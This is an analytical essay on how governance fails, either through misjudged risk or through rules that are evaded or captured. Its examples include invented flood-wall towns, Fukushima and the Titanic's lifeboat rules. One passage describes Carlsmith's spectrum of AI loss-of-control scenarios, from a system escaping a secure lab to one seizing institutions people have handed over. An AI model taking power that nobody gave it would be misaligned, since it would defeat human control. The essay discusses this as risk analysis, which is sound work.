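# Two ways governance fails: misjudged risks, and rules that are evaded or captured

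## What a governance failure is, and the two extremes

A governance failure happens when a rule or institution meant to prevent a harm does not prevent it. Building codes set how much load a beam must carry, capital rules set how much of its own money a bank must hold against losses, and several AI companies have published policies on the checks they will run before they release a more capable model. Any of these can fail because the people who wrote it misjudged the danger, so the harm happens even though everyone complies. An adequate rule can also fail because the people it binds ignore it, cheat, or win over the officials who should enforce it. These cases are hard to tell apart just after a disaster, but they need different remedies, because stricter inspection doesn't fix a rule aimed at the wrong danger and better forecasting doesn't prevent bribery.

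A *governance mechanism* is a law, standard, audit, institution or company policy meant to keep some actor's conduct within safe bounds. Its *designers* write it and decide what it covers. Its *targets* are the people or organisations whose conduct it should constrain. Usually someone else, such as an inspector, auditor or court, is responsible for enforcing it. One body can hold several of these roles. For example, an AI company that writes its own safety policy is both designer and target, and often inspector too.

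A *governance failure*, then, occurs when a mechanism does not prevent a harm that its designers wanted it to prevent and would have rejected. A flood wall has not failed if the town burns down, because it was not built to stop fires. The words "would have rejected" cover disasters that nobody thought of in advance. Designers never list everything that could go wrong, so it is enough that they would have said no at once if someone had shown them the outcome. The definition is clear enough for flagrant cases but less clear for borderline ones, such as when a rule permits a risky activity for its benefits and the activity then goes badly.

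The definition also applies to one harm at a time, so a wall that held against forty small floods and gave way to the next one failed in that last flood. Hudson, Hunter and Peckham (2019), in *Policy failure and the policy-implementation gap*, cite the political scientist Allan McConnell's observation that failure is seldom total and that even the classic policy disasters had some modest successes.

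### Three towns on a river

Three invented towns show what the distinction amounts to.

Lowbank requires every riverside owner to build a flood wall three metres high. The town's engineers chose the height from sixty years of river readings, in which the water never rose above two and a half metres. Every owner builds the wall, and the inspector measures each stretch and finds it correct. Then the river rises to four metres and Lowbank floods.

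Millbridge requires a five-metre wall. The builder stops at two metres, writes "five" on the form and keeps the money saved on stone, and the inspector signs the form. The river rises to four metres here as well. The required wall would have kept the town dry.

Lowbank is a pure case of *misjudgement*, the first of the two extremes, in which people apply the mechanism as designed but its designers were wrong about the risk or about what would reduce it. Lowbank's engineers were wrong about the risk. A town that was wrong about what would reduce it might forecast the flood exactly and build a high enough wall, but still flood because water comes up through the drains behind the wall. Misjudgement does not imply blame. Sixty years of readings is a respectable basis for a decision, and Lowbank's engineers may have done as well as anyone could have, even though they were wrong about the river.

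Millbridge is at the other extreme, where a mechanism would have worked if applied as designed but fails because its targets evade it or capture its enforcement. *Evasion* means that targets ignore the mechanism, conceal their breaches of it, or meet its wording while defeating its purpose. *Capture* means that targets get those who write or enforce the rule to serve the targets' interest instead of the public's. The builder's false form is evasion whatever the inspector's motive for signing it. Millbridge is also a case of capture if the builder had paid the inspector or spent years befriending him, but not if the inspector had forty walls to see in one afternoon and took the form on trust.

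Some failures don't fit neatly into either category. Suppose a third town, Stonehythe, required a three-metre wall, as Lowbank did, and everyone obeyed, but the river rose to four metres. Stonehythe had no engineers or readings of its own, so it took the three-metre figure from the builders' records. The builders, who had contracted to put up the whole wall for a fixed price, had left out the two worst winters. Nobody broke the rule, and the designers misjudged the risk, just as Lowbank's did. Yet it seems wrong to classify the two towns together, because in Stonehythe the rule's targets, the builders, caused the misjudgement. The distinction is less clear if the builders hid nothing and had simply never taken readings in winter, when they were not at work. In that case nobody deceived the council, but it still depended on the rule's targets for what it knew. Real cases are often similarly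 mixed. For example, the failure of Basel II, the international accord on bank capital, can be explained as regulators overlooking a risk or as banks working the rules.

### Risks that somebody chose

In a version of the Lowbank example with one fact changed, the engineers report that a flood above three metres comes once in two hundred years on average, and that a higher wall would cost as much as a new school. The council publishes the figures, and the town votes to build the school and the three-metre wall. If the yearly chance is 1 in 200 and the years are independent, the town has accepted a chance of 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent, of at least one such flood in fifty years. When water comes over the wall, it is a misfortune and perhaps a reason to vote differently next time, but it is not a governance failure in the sense used here, because the wall gave the protection the town chose.

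Drawing the line there is practical, because almost every rule short of a ban leaves some risk in place. Some pedestrians die under a speed limit of fifty kilometres an hour who would have survived under a limit of twenty. If each of those deaths counted as a failure of the speed limit, almost every rule would count as a failure, and the word would no longer distinguish one rule from another. The remedy also differs. Nobody in the new Lowbank has a false belief to correct, and nobody has cheated, so a resident who objects to the outcome disagrees with the town's priorities, and that disagreement is settled by argument and votes.

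The exclusion applies only to risks that people accept knowingly and legitimately. If the council hid the engineers' report, only a few officials accepted the risk, and they did so on behalf of a town that did not know about it. If the builders persuaded the council to choose the low wall for the builders' own profit, the case counts as capture.

A series of reasonable decisions can also add up to a change that nobody chose. Suppose the requirement starts at five metres, and four successive councils each vote openly to cut half a metre to pay for something worthwhile. No one votes on the full drop from five metres to three, or works out how it changes the odds of a flood. If the councillors would have refused the whole cut in a single vote, the flood that follows is still a governance failure, because they misjudged the risk.

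Two scales are easy to confuse here. The first runs from deliberate trade-off to malfunction, and measures how much of a disaster somebody chose. The second runs from misjudgement to evasion and capture, and sorts malfunctions by their cause. Lowbank and Millbridge illustrate the two ends of the second scale, both of which are unintended. They can't serve as the two ends of the first, because nobody in the original Lowbank chose to flood, and neither did the council of Millbridge.

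Joe Carlsmith, who writes about the danger that advanced AI systems take power from humans, faces the same problem in his own field. He does not count a voluntary transfer of power to AI systems as a loss of control. He describes a spectrum of loss-of-control scenarios according to how much power the systems held before they turned on anyone. At one end, people keep the system locked in a secure laboratory and it escapes. At the other, people have already handed over the companies, the courts and the armies. Both scenarios belong on the spectrum because the systems go on to take something that nobody gave them. What people gave away beforehand only made this easier. An accepted risk can make it easier for governance to fail in much the same way. If a town knowingly builds with only half a metre to spare, a dishonest builder will use up that margin sooner than a larger one.

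### Earlier versions of the distinction

Evaluators of social programmes were already drawing a similar distinction around 1970. Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland (1976), in *Evaluation Research*, reproduce a model by the sociologist Edward Suchman in which an activity should start a causal process, which should then bring about the desired effect. Suchman calls it program failure when the activity does not start the process, and theory failure when the process runs but the effect does not follow. Later evaluators mostly use "implementation failure" for problems early in this chain. Funnell and Rogers (2011), in *The Essence of Program Theory*, describe it as "not done right" and contrast it with theory failure, where people did the thing right and it still did not work.

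Funnell and Rogers use the example of a made-up scheme that gives each participant seven apples a week to improve their health. An evaluator who measures only health at the end cannot tell why the scheme failed, so Funnell and Rogers check the steps in order. If the apples never arrived, the implementation failed. If people ate the apples and their vitamin C levels rose but their health stayed the same, the theory was wrong. The case where the apples arrive but nobody eats them is more awkward. They call this an "engagement or adherence failure" and treat it as a sign that the planners had a poor theory of how to change people's behaviour.

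Applied to regulation, that reading would treat all disobedience as a design error. This is partly right, since a council that sends one inspector to forty walls has designed its rule badly. But unlike a person who leaves an apple in the bowl, who gains nothing and has nothing to hide, the Millbridge builder earned the price of three metres of wall and had good reason to hide it from the council. Programme evaluation developed around schemes that offer people something, and it has no term for a participant who profits when the scheme fails.

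Even without such a participant, the two failures can be hard to tell apart. Chatterjee and colleagues object to stopping at a verdict of program failure. They argue that if the activity did not start the causal process, that is also a reason to doubt the theory behind it. They describe a 1969 study by Northcutt of a Florida county where thirty-three organisations had set up a joint service to coordinate care for patients coming home from state mental hospitals. After two years, interviewers compared those patients with patients in a similar county that had no coordinator. In the coordinated county, 71.9 per cent had received services from a community agency, compared with 91.7 per cent in the other county; 36.3 per cent had their first contact within a month of leaving hospital, compared with 81.3 per cent; and 46.9 per cent went back to hospital, compared with 38.5 per cent.

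The figures compare only two counties, so they are weak evidence, but the case is still useful for practicing diagnosis. No one had cheated, and the failure can be explained in two ways. One is that the county never really coordinated anything, which is a failure of implementation. The other is that coordination was the wrong remedy for people who lacked jobs, income and housing. Chatterjee and colleagues consider both explanations. They also quote Carol Weiss, another founder of the field, who argued that anyone who takes evaluation results seriously will have to experiment more fundamentally.

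Public policy scholars also use a three-part version. In the 1980s the British scholars Brian Hogwood and Lewis Gunn attributed policy failure to bad execution, bad policy or bad luck, and this formula is still in use. Lewis and Mildon (2025), in *Reducing policy failure means addressing policy implementation*, open with nearly the same words and give pandemics, natural disasters and political upheaval as examples of bad luck. That category needs care when a mechanism exists to deal with natural disasters. A town that accepted the risk of a 1-in-200 flood was unlucky if the flood came in the third year, but if the council had believed the river could not rise that high, it misjudged the risk.

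Bad execution covers much more than evasion and capture. Lewis and Mildon worry that proven services do not spread. By their figures, it takes an average of 17 years for 14 per cent of proven healthcare interventions to come into wide use. They recommend planning, dedicated teams and better skills. These remedies suit people who would do the right thing if they could, but more training would not have got the wall in Millbridge raised.

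Hudson and colleagues report Weaver's 2009 list of obstacles to compliance, which shows how varied they are. The people a policy targets may lack the resources to comply even if they want to, the authority to take the necessary decision, or the information that would make compliance more likely. Weaver also lists the difficulty of monitoring, as well as hostility and mistrust, which are closer to the Millbridge case. Hudson and colleagues add the front-line officials whom Michael Lipsky called street-level bureaucrats. Each of them uses a little discretion, and their small decisions together can reshape a policy without any effort by the people it targets.

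Suppose the Millbridge builder is honest. He runs out of stone at two metres and tells the council, which has no money to send him. An evaluator would rightly call the unfinished wall an implementation failure. The builder did not evade the rule, because he concealed nothing and did not choose to stop, and he did not capture the council, because he won nobody over. The council did not misjudge the river either, since it asked for a wall that was high enough. The extreme that Millbridge represents requires the targets to ignore the rule, hide a breach, exploit the wording, or win over the enforcer. Honest inability to comply falls outside both extremes and is probably common.

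Sociologists of organisations arrived at the same distinction through their work on *decoupling*. For a long time the term meant a gap between policy and practice, in which an organisation adopts a policy because outsiders expect one but carries on its daily work as before. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that this usage obscures a second gap, between means and ends, in which the organisation carries out its policy but the policy does little for the goal. They think this second gap is now more common and more consequential, because demands for accountability push organisations to match their practice to their policies. Where nobody can see whether the means serve the ends, they expect monitoring and evaluation to make organisations more complicated internally, keep them in perpetual reform, and often divert resources from their core goals,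 so closing the first gap can worsen the second.

Lowbank has a gap between means and ends, and Millbridge has one between policy and practice, but these categories fit the two failures only loosely. A policy that goes unpractised is typically the organisation's own, adopted for show, so the designer and the target are the same body and there may be no outside inspector to win over. That describes a company's voluntary safety policy better than a law. Misjudgement, as defined here, also requires designers who were wrong about the risk or the remedy, whereas a gap between means and ends can exist without anyone being mistaken. For example, a firm can put its staff through a yearly training course that nobody there believes in.

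Stonehythe fits none of these schemes well. An evaluator would class it as theory failure, Hogwood and Gunn as bad policy, and Bromley and Powell as a problem of means and ends. Each would correctly identify which link in the chain broke, but would miss that it broke because the council had taken it from the builders.

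## How to test where a failure lies

You can usually locate a failure with the *full-compliance test*, which is to ask whether the harm would still have occurred if everyone had fully applied the rule as written. If so, the fault lies in the rule, as in Lowbank, where everyone obeyed it. If not, the fault lies with the people who had to obey or enforce the rule, as in Millbridge, where the required wall would have held.

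The test asks whether the harm would still have happened if everyone, including the inspector, had followed the rule as it stood. Keeping the rule fixed is hard after a flood, when anyone can see how high the wall should have been. The test also requires a judgement about something that never happened. For a wall, this only means comparing the height the rule required with the height the water reached, but for a bank or a power station it can take experts years.

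A disaster can expose a breach of the rules that did not cause it. Suppose a fourth town, Coldford, requires a three-metre flood wall, its builder stops at two metres, and the river rises to four. The missing metre will probably lead the news, but the river would have risen a metre above even the full wall. The builder committed fraud and the town should prosecute him, but his fraud did not decide whether Coldford flooded. It may still have made the flood more harmful, because a higher wall would have delayed the water and some people might have had time to leave. Anyone using the test therefore has to say which harm they mean. A breach on its own is also weak evidence of cause, because close inspection of almost any large organisation turns up a broken rule.

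A better rule would not have saved Coldford either, because the same builder would still have stopped at two metres if the council had required five. The town needed both repairs, and a yes-or-no test cannot show how much each one mattered.

### Four levels of expected harm

Numbers help here. Take a whole valley of riverside towns under one flood rule, and let *expected harm* be the average number of floods in a century. These are invented figures:

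| | Compliance the rule really gets | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rule (three metres) | 8 | 6 |
| Best rule then knowable (five metres) | 7 | 2 |

The valley now has eight floods a century. With the better rule, fully obeyed, it would have two, so six are avoidable.

How many of those six floods come from poor compliance depends on which repair the valley makes first. If it enforces the present rule first, floods fall from eight to six, so compliance accounts for two. If it raises the required height first, floods fall only from eight to seven, because many builders still stop short. Full compliance then cuts them from seven to two, so it accounts for five. The builders are equally dishonest in both calculations, but compliance prevents more floods when the required wall is higher. Enforcement alone prevents two floods, a better rule alone prevents one, and preventing the other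 three takes both repairs.

Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, proposed a way to divide such joint gains in 1953. His problem was how to share a coalition's winnings among its members. The *Shapley value* takes every order in which the members could join, works out what each adds on joining, and averages the results. With two repairs there are only two orders:

- Compliance adds 2 if repaired first and 5 if repaired last, an average of 3.5.
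- The rule adds 1 if repaired first and 4 if repaired last, an average of 2.5.

With two repairs, the method amounts to giving each one what it achieves alone plus half of what they achieve only together. The shares are 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 and 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, which sum to six, as they should.

Splitting those three floods equally is a reasonable convention when there is no reason to put either repair first, but no fact about the valley makes the builders responsible for half of them. On a scale from 0 (pure misjudgement) to 1 (pure evasion or capture), the valley is at 0.33 if compliance is repaired first, 0.83 if it is repaired last, and about 0.58 on average. It has a single position only if full compliance would prevent the same number of floods under either rule, which would mean that the two faults do not interact.

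The average can also hide whether a town needs both repairs or only one. In Coldford neither repair works without the other, so the Shapley value gives each half the credit. Ashwater requires a wall of four and a half metres, but its builder always stops one metre short. When the river rises to four metres, it comes over his wall of three and a half. Honest building would have kept the town dry, but so would a requirement of five and a half metres, even with the same builder. Either repair is enough, and the Shapley value again gives each half the credit. Both towns therefore fall in the middle of the line, although Coldford must pay for both repairs and Ashwater can choose the cheaper one.

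A council with money for one repair should not use the average either. In the valley, enforcement would prevent two floods and a higher requirement would prevent one. The council should compare those benefits first, and then the cost of each repair.

### One line or two axes

Two axes work better than a single line. One measures how good the rule is, and the other measures how fully people apply it. Lowbank has a poor rule and full compliance, Millbridge has a good rule and poor compliance, and Coldford does badly on both. A single line would put Coldford in the middle, along with any town whose rule and builders are both only slightly at fault. Two axes keep those towns apart, and nobody has to divide three shared floods between two causes. To choose a repair, someone still has to estimate the harm at all four levels, because the axes describe only a town's present condition, not what would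 happen if it changed.

The single line also assumes that compliance does no harm. Dunlop (2020), in *Implementation Failures as Learning Pathologies*, describes a case where compliance did harm. The European Union set its member states ambitious targets for using plant-based fuels to cut carbon dioxide emissions. In 2008 new evidence showed that the incentives were so strong that they had raised emissions, because growers in the global south changed how they used land to supply European vehicles. Fuller compliance would presumably have raised emissions further. In the table, the figure for the actual rule under full compliance would be higher than the figure for actual compliance, so compliance would have a negative share of the blame. The EU cut the targets but kept the aim of reducing emissions with plant-based fuels.

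The axes don't show where a fault came from, so Lowbank and Stonehythe occupy the same point. Measuring the walls doesn't show who caused the rule to be wrong.

### Luck, incapacity and missing rules

Even with the best knowable rule and perfect obedience, the valley would still have two floods a century. If the designers had the odds right, such a flood is bad luck rather than the result of misjudgement or cheating, so it does not belong on a line that sorts avoidable failures by cause. Officials have an obvious motive to claim that any given flood was one of these unavoidable floods.

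Honest incapacity is harder to spot, because the test does not distinguish it from cheating. Dunlop cites a scheme in Scotland for telling family doctors when the police had assessed a woman as being at high risk of domestic abuse. The scheme was not implemented because the recording system was too complex and the protocol too hard to read. Full compliance might have protected some of those women, so the test gives the same result as for Millbridge, even though nobody gained from the failure or hid it. Whoever applies the test therefore also has to ask whether the people concerned could have complied. In the valley, full compliance with the present rule would prevent two floods. If one of them comes from builders who cheat and the other from towns that cannot afford the stone, inspectors will prevent only the first.

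If a town has no flood rule, there is nothing to disobey, so the answer to the test is yes, which suggests misjudgement. That is correct if nobody imagined a flood, but the council may instead have drafted a rule and dropped it when builders objected, or lacked the legal power to make one. Strictly speaking, a place with no governance mechanism cannot have a governance failure. Usually, though, a wider mechanism exists, such as an agency with a general duty to keep nuclear plants safe, and the missing rule is a failure of that agency.

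### Compared with what could have been known

Much of the diagnosis depends on the words "then knowable" in the lower row of the table. Suppose nobody in the valley could have known that three metres was too low. The actual rule would then be the best knowable one, the lower row would match the upper row, and avoidable harm would fall from six floods to two, both due to poor compliance. The valley would move to the evasion and capture end of the line, even though its walls and builders had not changed.

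This also determines how to classify the Lowbank flood. If the engineers' river readings were the only evidence anyone could have consulted, the misjudgement was unavoidable, and the flood counts as harm that no repair available at the time could have prevented. If the church in the next village had an old flood mark carved into its wall at four and a half metres, the engineers could have known better.

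After the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident in Japan in March 2011, the defence was that the tsunami had been "beyond assumptions". In the *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012), the Japanese government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations distinguished two meanings of that phrase. It could mean that even the most advanced science could not have predicted the event, or that planners with limited money had excluded events they considered improbable and one of them happened. After reviewing a decade or so of seismology and disaster planning, the committee concluded that the second meaning applied to the tsunami.

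Investigators also have to decide how much foresight to expect. In *Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, Flory (2015) told the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that promotes nuclear energy and publishes safety standards for it, that the agency had measured Fukushima against the safety standards in place at the time. That is fair to the people involved, who could not have followed standards that nobody had written, but it is lenient when the standards lagged behind the science. The Investigation Committee found that official probability estimates rested on the few earthquakes and tsunamis with detailed records and left out ancient ones known only from historical documents. Someone who went looking could have known more than the standards contained. How hard they should have looked is a matter of judgement, because a warning that later came true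 is much harder to pick out beforehand, among others that came to nothing, than afterwards.

### Failure as a label

The calculation so far assumes that a neutral person fills in the table. Bovens and 't Hart (2016), in *Revisiting the study of policy failures*, doubt that this is often the case. They argue that a policy's supporters and critics compete to label it a success or a failure, and that evidence is only one of the means they use. They distinguish programmatic evaluation, which measures a policy's costs and results, from political evaluation, which concerns its reputation.

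A programme's results and its reputation can differ sharply. During the global financial crisis, Australia subsidised home insulation as part of a A$42 billion stimulus. Four young apprentices died by electrocution during some 200,000 installations, and house fires increased. According to Bovens and 't Hart, the death rate was lower than the industry's average. But all four deaths came within a few weeks, the press and the opposition seized on them, and the government closed the programme and the minister lost his job. Some analysts blamed poor policy design, while others thought the government could have avoided the label of failure with better public relations.

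Their comparison of the French and Spanish blood supplies in the early years of AIDS shows a starker contrast. In France, a limited number of people contracted HIV from infected blood, and a former prime minister stood trial in a criminal court over the scandal. Spain's authorities were far less effective and many more avoidable infections followed, but there was little or no political consequence.

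Bovens and 't Hart write mainly about whether a policy counts as a failure, and they accept that in some cases, such as the regulation of banks before 2008, few observers would hesitate to say it does. Even then, people have reason to dispute the kind of failure, because each diagnosis has different consequences for those involved. A finding of misjudgement embarrasses the officials who wrote the rule, a finding of evasion embarrasses the company that broke it, and a finding of bad luck suits both. The full-compliance test still has a factual answer, because whether the river would have come over a five-metre wall doesn't depend on what the newspapers said. But a published diagnosis needs checking against the evidence and against the position of whoever made it.

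### Three inquiries into Fukushima

We can do that kind of check for Fukushima because three official bodies studied the accident. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's outside power supply. A tsunami then flooded the emergency generators, operators could not keep the reactors cool, and three reactor cores were damaged. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the plant. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

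*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (NAIIC, 2012) gave the harshest verdict, calling the accident "manmade" and blaming collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Japan's parliament had created the commission independently of the bureaucracy. It interviewed 1,167 people and had to use parliament's power to demand documents from NISA. Documents it obtained this way concerned station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant. NISA had told the operators that they need not consider it, and had then asked them to write a report explaining why not.

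NAIIC also traced two omissions. New earthquake guidelines in 2006 required operators to reassess their plants by June 2009, but TEPCO moved its own deadline to January 2016 without asking anyone. NISA tacitly accepted the delay, and by March 2011 TEPCO had reinforced nothing at reactors 1 to 3. The second omission was that NISA wrote no regulation for tsunamis, although both it and TEPCO had known since 2006 that one reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. To estimate wave heights, NISA relied on a Japan Society of Civil Engineers method that, according to NAIIC, the power companies had improperly helped to shape.

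NAIIC would place Fukushima at or near capture, but parts of its report suggest other explanations. One passage attributes "regulatory capture" to the regulators' lack of expertise, which is closer to incapacity. In his preface, the chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. He thought other Japanese people in the same posts might well have done the same. If national habits were enough to produce the accident, the industry would have had little need to win over the regulators.

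The government's committee, which the cabinet set up in May 2011, was gentler. The Investigation Committee blamed a "myth of safety", a belief among operators and government that a severe accident could not happen in Japan. It thought TEPCO had lacked urgency and imagination about large tsunamis. It called official planning for the Fukushima coast "reasonable to a certain extent", but did not accept this as an excuse for the government. It explained that before the accident Japan had an established method for calculating the risk to a plant from earthquakes but not from tsunamis, and that NISA had too few staff to keep up with foreign regulators. According to the *Introduction* to its final report, the committee discussed forming a separate team on legal regulation but decided that its three existing teams covered the issues well enough. Its findings point mainly to misjudged risk.

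The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) drew on 180 experts from 42 countries and 341 reference documents. In the foreword, the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, wrote that a major factor was the assumption that so large an accident was "simply unthinkable", which operators accepted and neither regulators nor the government challenged. He added that several bodies had shared responsibility without clear lines of authority, and that some of the contributing factors were not unique to Japan. A later IAEA presentation (2016) states that all the parties shared the belief in safety and reinforced it in one another. This too attributes the failure to misjudgement, but it doesn't establish who persuaded whom.

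Each verdict fits its author's position. NAIIC told parliament that its report was meant to strengthen parliament's oversight, and its first recommendation was a permanent parliamentary committee to supervise the regulator. The cabinet's committee found the cabinet's planners fairly reasonable. The IAEA, whose statute commits it to expanding the use of atomic energy, blamed a mistaken belief, which is easier to correct than a corrupted regulator. But the NISA papers on station blackout are equally damaging regardless of who published them.

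The inquiries agree that people wrongly believed the plants were safe, but disagree about why the belief survived. NAIIC argues that it survived because it was convenient, since new rules would have interrupted reactor operations and helped people who were suing the companies. It documents that the regulator deferred to the industry, but has more trouble showing that an independent regulator with the same immature methods for assessing tsunamis would have demanded a higher defence. A finding of capture depends on that kind of proof. The 2006 warning supports NAIIC's case, since it shows that some people knew of the danger by then. It also weakens the view that Japan had chosen to accept the risk of low defences, because NISA told the public nothing about its tsunami evaluations and kept no records of them.

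The full-compliance test can't yet be used to locate the failure, because the result depends on what broke first. TEPCO and Amano blamed the tsunami. If they were right, no regulation required the protection that the plant lacked, and full compliance would not have saved it. NAIIC suspected that the earthquake had cracked a pipe in reactor 1 before the tsunami arrived, causing a small coolant leak. In that case, the reinforcements that TEPCO had put off until 2016 might have helped, and part of the failure was a breach that the regulator tolerated. The reinforcements might still not have been enough, because NAIIC also found that the shaking exceeded what the new guidelines assumed. Much of the piping that would have to be inspected to find out what broke first is inside the reactor containment, and NAIIC expected it to remain out of reach for many years.

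## Misjudgement: rules that were obeyed and did not prevent the harm

The diagnosis at Fukushima depends partly on a pipe that nobody can inspect. Other cases are clearer because all sides agree that people obeyed the rule, so the remaining question is where its designers went wrong. They can make four kinds of mistake. They may guard against the wrong hazard, underestimate the right one, regulate an easily counted proxy that turns out not to track the hazard, or rely on people or machines to behave in ways they don't.

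The right repair depends on which error occurred. Raising the required number fixes a rule that set it too low, but does little for a rule that measures the wrong thing.

Sociologist John Downer's *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019) describes a near miss in which a regulator looked for the wrong hazard. In his account, a German company altered a common bacterium in the late 1990s so that it would turn farm waste into alcohol. Farmers could sell the alcohol and spread the leftover sludge on their fields. When researchers in Oregon added sludge containing the live bacteria to soil where wheat was growing, the wheat died within two weeks. The US Environmental Protection Agency's initial tests had used sterile soil, which lacked the organisms through which the bacterium did its damage. The agency's procedures suited chemicals better than living things. The bacterium never reached a field, and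 the lead researcher withdrew her claim that the agency had formally approved field trials, so the case shows a gap in the tests rather than a disaster.

The European fuel targets that raised emissions were based on a wrong model of behaviour, which left out how growers would respond. The *Titanic* is the best-known case of a rule based on a wrong estimate of a hazard's size.

### The *Titanic*'s lifeboats

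When the *Titanic* struck an iceberg and sank in April 1912, it had more lifeboat places than British law required and about half as many as it needed. Lord Mersey led the official investigation, the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, and the part of its report called *Board of Trade's Administration* gives these figures:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Lifeboat places the rules required | 962 |
| Places the ship carried | 1,178 |
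| People aboard | 2,201 |
| People the ship could lawfully carry | 3,547 |

The Board of Trade, the government department responsible for merchant shipping, had issued the rule in 1894. A table set the minimum number and total volume of boats according to a ship's gross tonnage, a measure of its size. The requirement rose with tonnage up to 10,000 tons, and every ship above that needed sixteen boats with a total volume of 5,500 cubic feet. Large emigrant ships had to add three-quarters more, or 4,125 cubic feet, in extra boats or rafts. The combined 9,625 cubic feet gave room for 962 people at ten cubic feet each. There seemed little point in extending the table further, because the largest emigrant steamer afloat when the Board drew it up measured 12,952 tons, but the *Titanic* measured 46,328.

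This is clearly a misjudgement by the full-compliance test, because the owners exceeded the rule by 216 places and 1,023 people still had no place in a boat. During the *Testimony of Sir Walter J. Howell, recalled*, another part of the inquiry's record, the Attorney-General put the number saved at 703, which means that some 475 places went unused. Doubling the number of boats would therefore not have doubled the number of survivors. The rule was also based on the mistaken assumption that a crew would fill the places it had.

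Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's Nautical Adviser from 1896 to 1911, had advised against raising the scale. In the *Testimony of Sir Alfred Chalmers*, he said he had found the Atlantic trade "the safest mode of travel in the world", and he thought a government department should not impose rules on it while its record was clean. He added that ships were getting stronger and had better watertight compartments and wireless telegraphy, and that the companies had agreed on routes that reduced the danger from ice and fog. In his experience, a crew could quickly launch no more than sixteen boats and their supplements, and any more would need sailors with no other duties. The owners were also already fitting more boats than the law required.

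The sinking did not change Chalmers's mind. He thought fewer boats might have saved more people, because the officers would have taken care to fill them. Counsel pointed out that even full boats would have left many people on the ship. Chalmers agreed that this refuted his argument, but he continued to hold it.

His point about launching boats was serious. The clean record was weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of it came from smaller ships. It might show that a ship was unlikely to sink on a crossing, but not how many people would die if one did, and that number grew as ships got larger. Lowbank's engineers made a similar mistake when they relied on sixty quiet years to judge how badly the river could flood.

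Mersey saw "much force" in the explanation but ruled that it did not justify the delay, because some owners had recognised that the old scale was insufficient and exceeded it, and the Board itself had begun to consider revising it before Chalmers retired.

The Board could have seen much earlier that the law required too few lifeboats. In 1886 a committee of its own officers examined an older law that required a ship with 1,200 people aboard to carry boats for only 216. The committee wanted owners to carry enough boats and rafts combined for everyone aboard. A House of Commons committee said much the same a year later, at least for moderate weather. In February 1911 the Board's principal ship surveyor drafted a scale that would have given the *Titanic* about 2,490 places, more than enough for everyone aboard the night it sank. His draft also allowed fewer places on ships with good watertight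 compartments, which would have reduced the total to 1,750.

Many of these experts believed that passengers were safer aboard a well-built ship than in its lifeboats, and the discount reflected that belief. The *Report of Life-Saving Appliances Subcommittee*, from an advisory committee in July 1911, went further. It proposed raising the requirement for the largest ships to 14,525 cubic feet, or about 1,450 places, but exempting ships with efficient watertight compartments and wireless from the extra boats. The *Titanic* had wireless and probably met the standard for compartments, so under the proposal it could have sailed with 830 places, fewer than the old rule required. The Board never put the proposal into effect. Chalmers's successor told the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry that only doubts about the design of the lifeboats had delayed it.

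Mersey concluded in *Powers of the Board re Design of Vessels* that the ship's builders had made it well "to meet the contingencies which she was intended to meet". The lifeboat rule could also be described as well made for the contingencies it was intended to meet.

### How far the shipowners were responsible

There are signs that shipowners influenced the scale, and if they kept it low, this would be a less pure case of misjudgement. Encyclopedia Titanica's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1888* reproduces a notice showing that the committee behind the original rules elected Thomas Ismay as its chairman. Ismay had founded the White Star Line, which later owned the *Titanic*. By law, shipowners held five of the committee's fifteen seats, and Howell, its former secretary, said that its members had commercial considerations in mind.

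The 1911 committee looked similar. Its chairman, Sir Norman Hill, was secretary of the Liverpool Steamship Owners' Association (*Testimony of Sir Norman Hill*). Alexander Carlisle, who signed its report, had run the shipyard that built the *Titanic*. According to the *Testimony of Alexander Carlisle, cont*, he had ordered davits, the cranes that lower lifeboats, which could each handle four boats. He said White Star then put off deciding how many boats to fit and, in his view, was "waiting to see what the Board of Trade would require". He also said he had signed the committee's report although he thought its lifeboat scale was too low. Hill called Carlisle's account of the committee "pure invention" and said Carlisle had himself brought a nearly identical scale to the meeting. Mersey was satisfied with Hill's version.

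None of this explains the standstill between 1894 and 1911 very well. Chalmers did not put the question to the committee until White Star planned the *Olympic*, the *Titanic*'s sister ship. He distrusted committees, and told the inquiry that an advisory committee would settle on fewer boats than the owners fitted voluntarily. The figure of 830 supports his view. He called the ship's commercial value a "subsidiary" consideration, and nothing in his account suggests that an owner pressured him. A representative of the seamen's union also signed the 1911 report.

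The fairest reading is that the owners helped shape the original rule and would have benefited from the proposed one, but that the requirement stayed too low for seventeen years mainly because an official, Chalmers, was confident it was high enough. He may have picked up some of that confidence from the industry, in which case the industry contributed a little to his misjudgement.

### Reasonable beliefs that were false

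The Board had warnings it could have acted on, but Downer is interested in cases where the designers did nothing wrong. He calls a failure an *epistemic accident* if it happens because a belief built into a design proves false, even though experts had sound reasons for holding it beforehand.

His argument starts with testing. A safety test has to differ from the real world in some ways, or it would be as dangerous as the thing it tests. Testers can control only a limited number of conditions, while the number that might matter is potentially endless. Any test may therefore leave out a condition that turns out to be decisive, and the only way to check is to run more tests with the same weakness. Some accidents come from false beliefs about how a system works, and even the best-supported beliefs are somewhat uncertain. Downer therefore argues that some accidents will come from beliefs that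 people had good reason to trust.

His main example is Aloha Airlines flight 243, which he examines in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010). On 28 April 1988 the Boeing 737 had climbed to 24,000 feet on a short trip between Hawaiian islands when an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage tore off. The pilots landed the plane, but one flight attendant died and sixty-five people were injured. Federal investigators found that salt water had seeped between layers of the aluminium skin, corroded them and pushed them apart. This put stress on the rivets, and cracks spread from them until the structure gave way.

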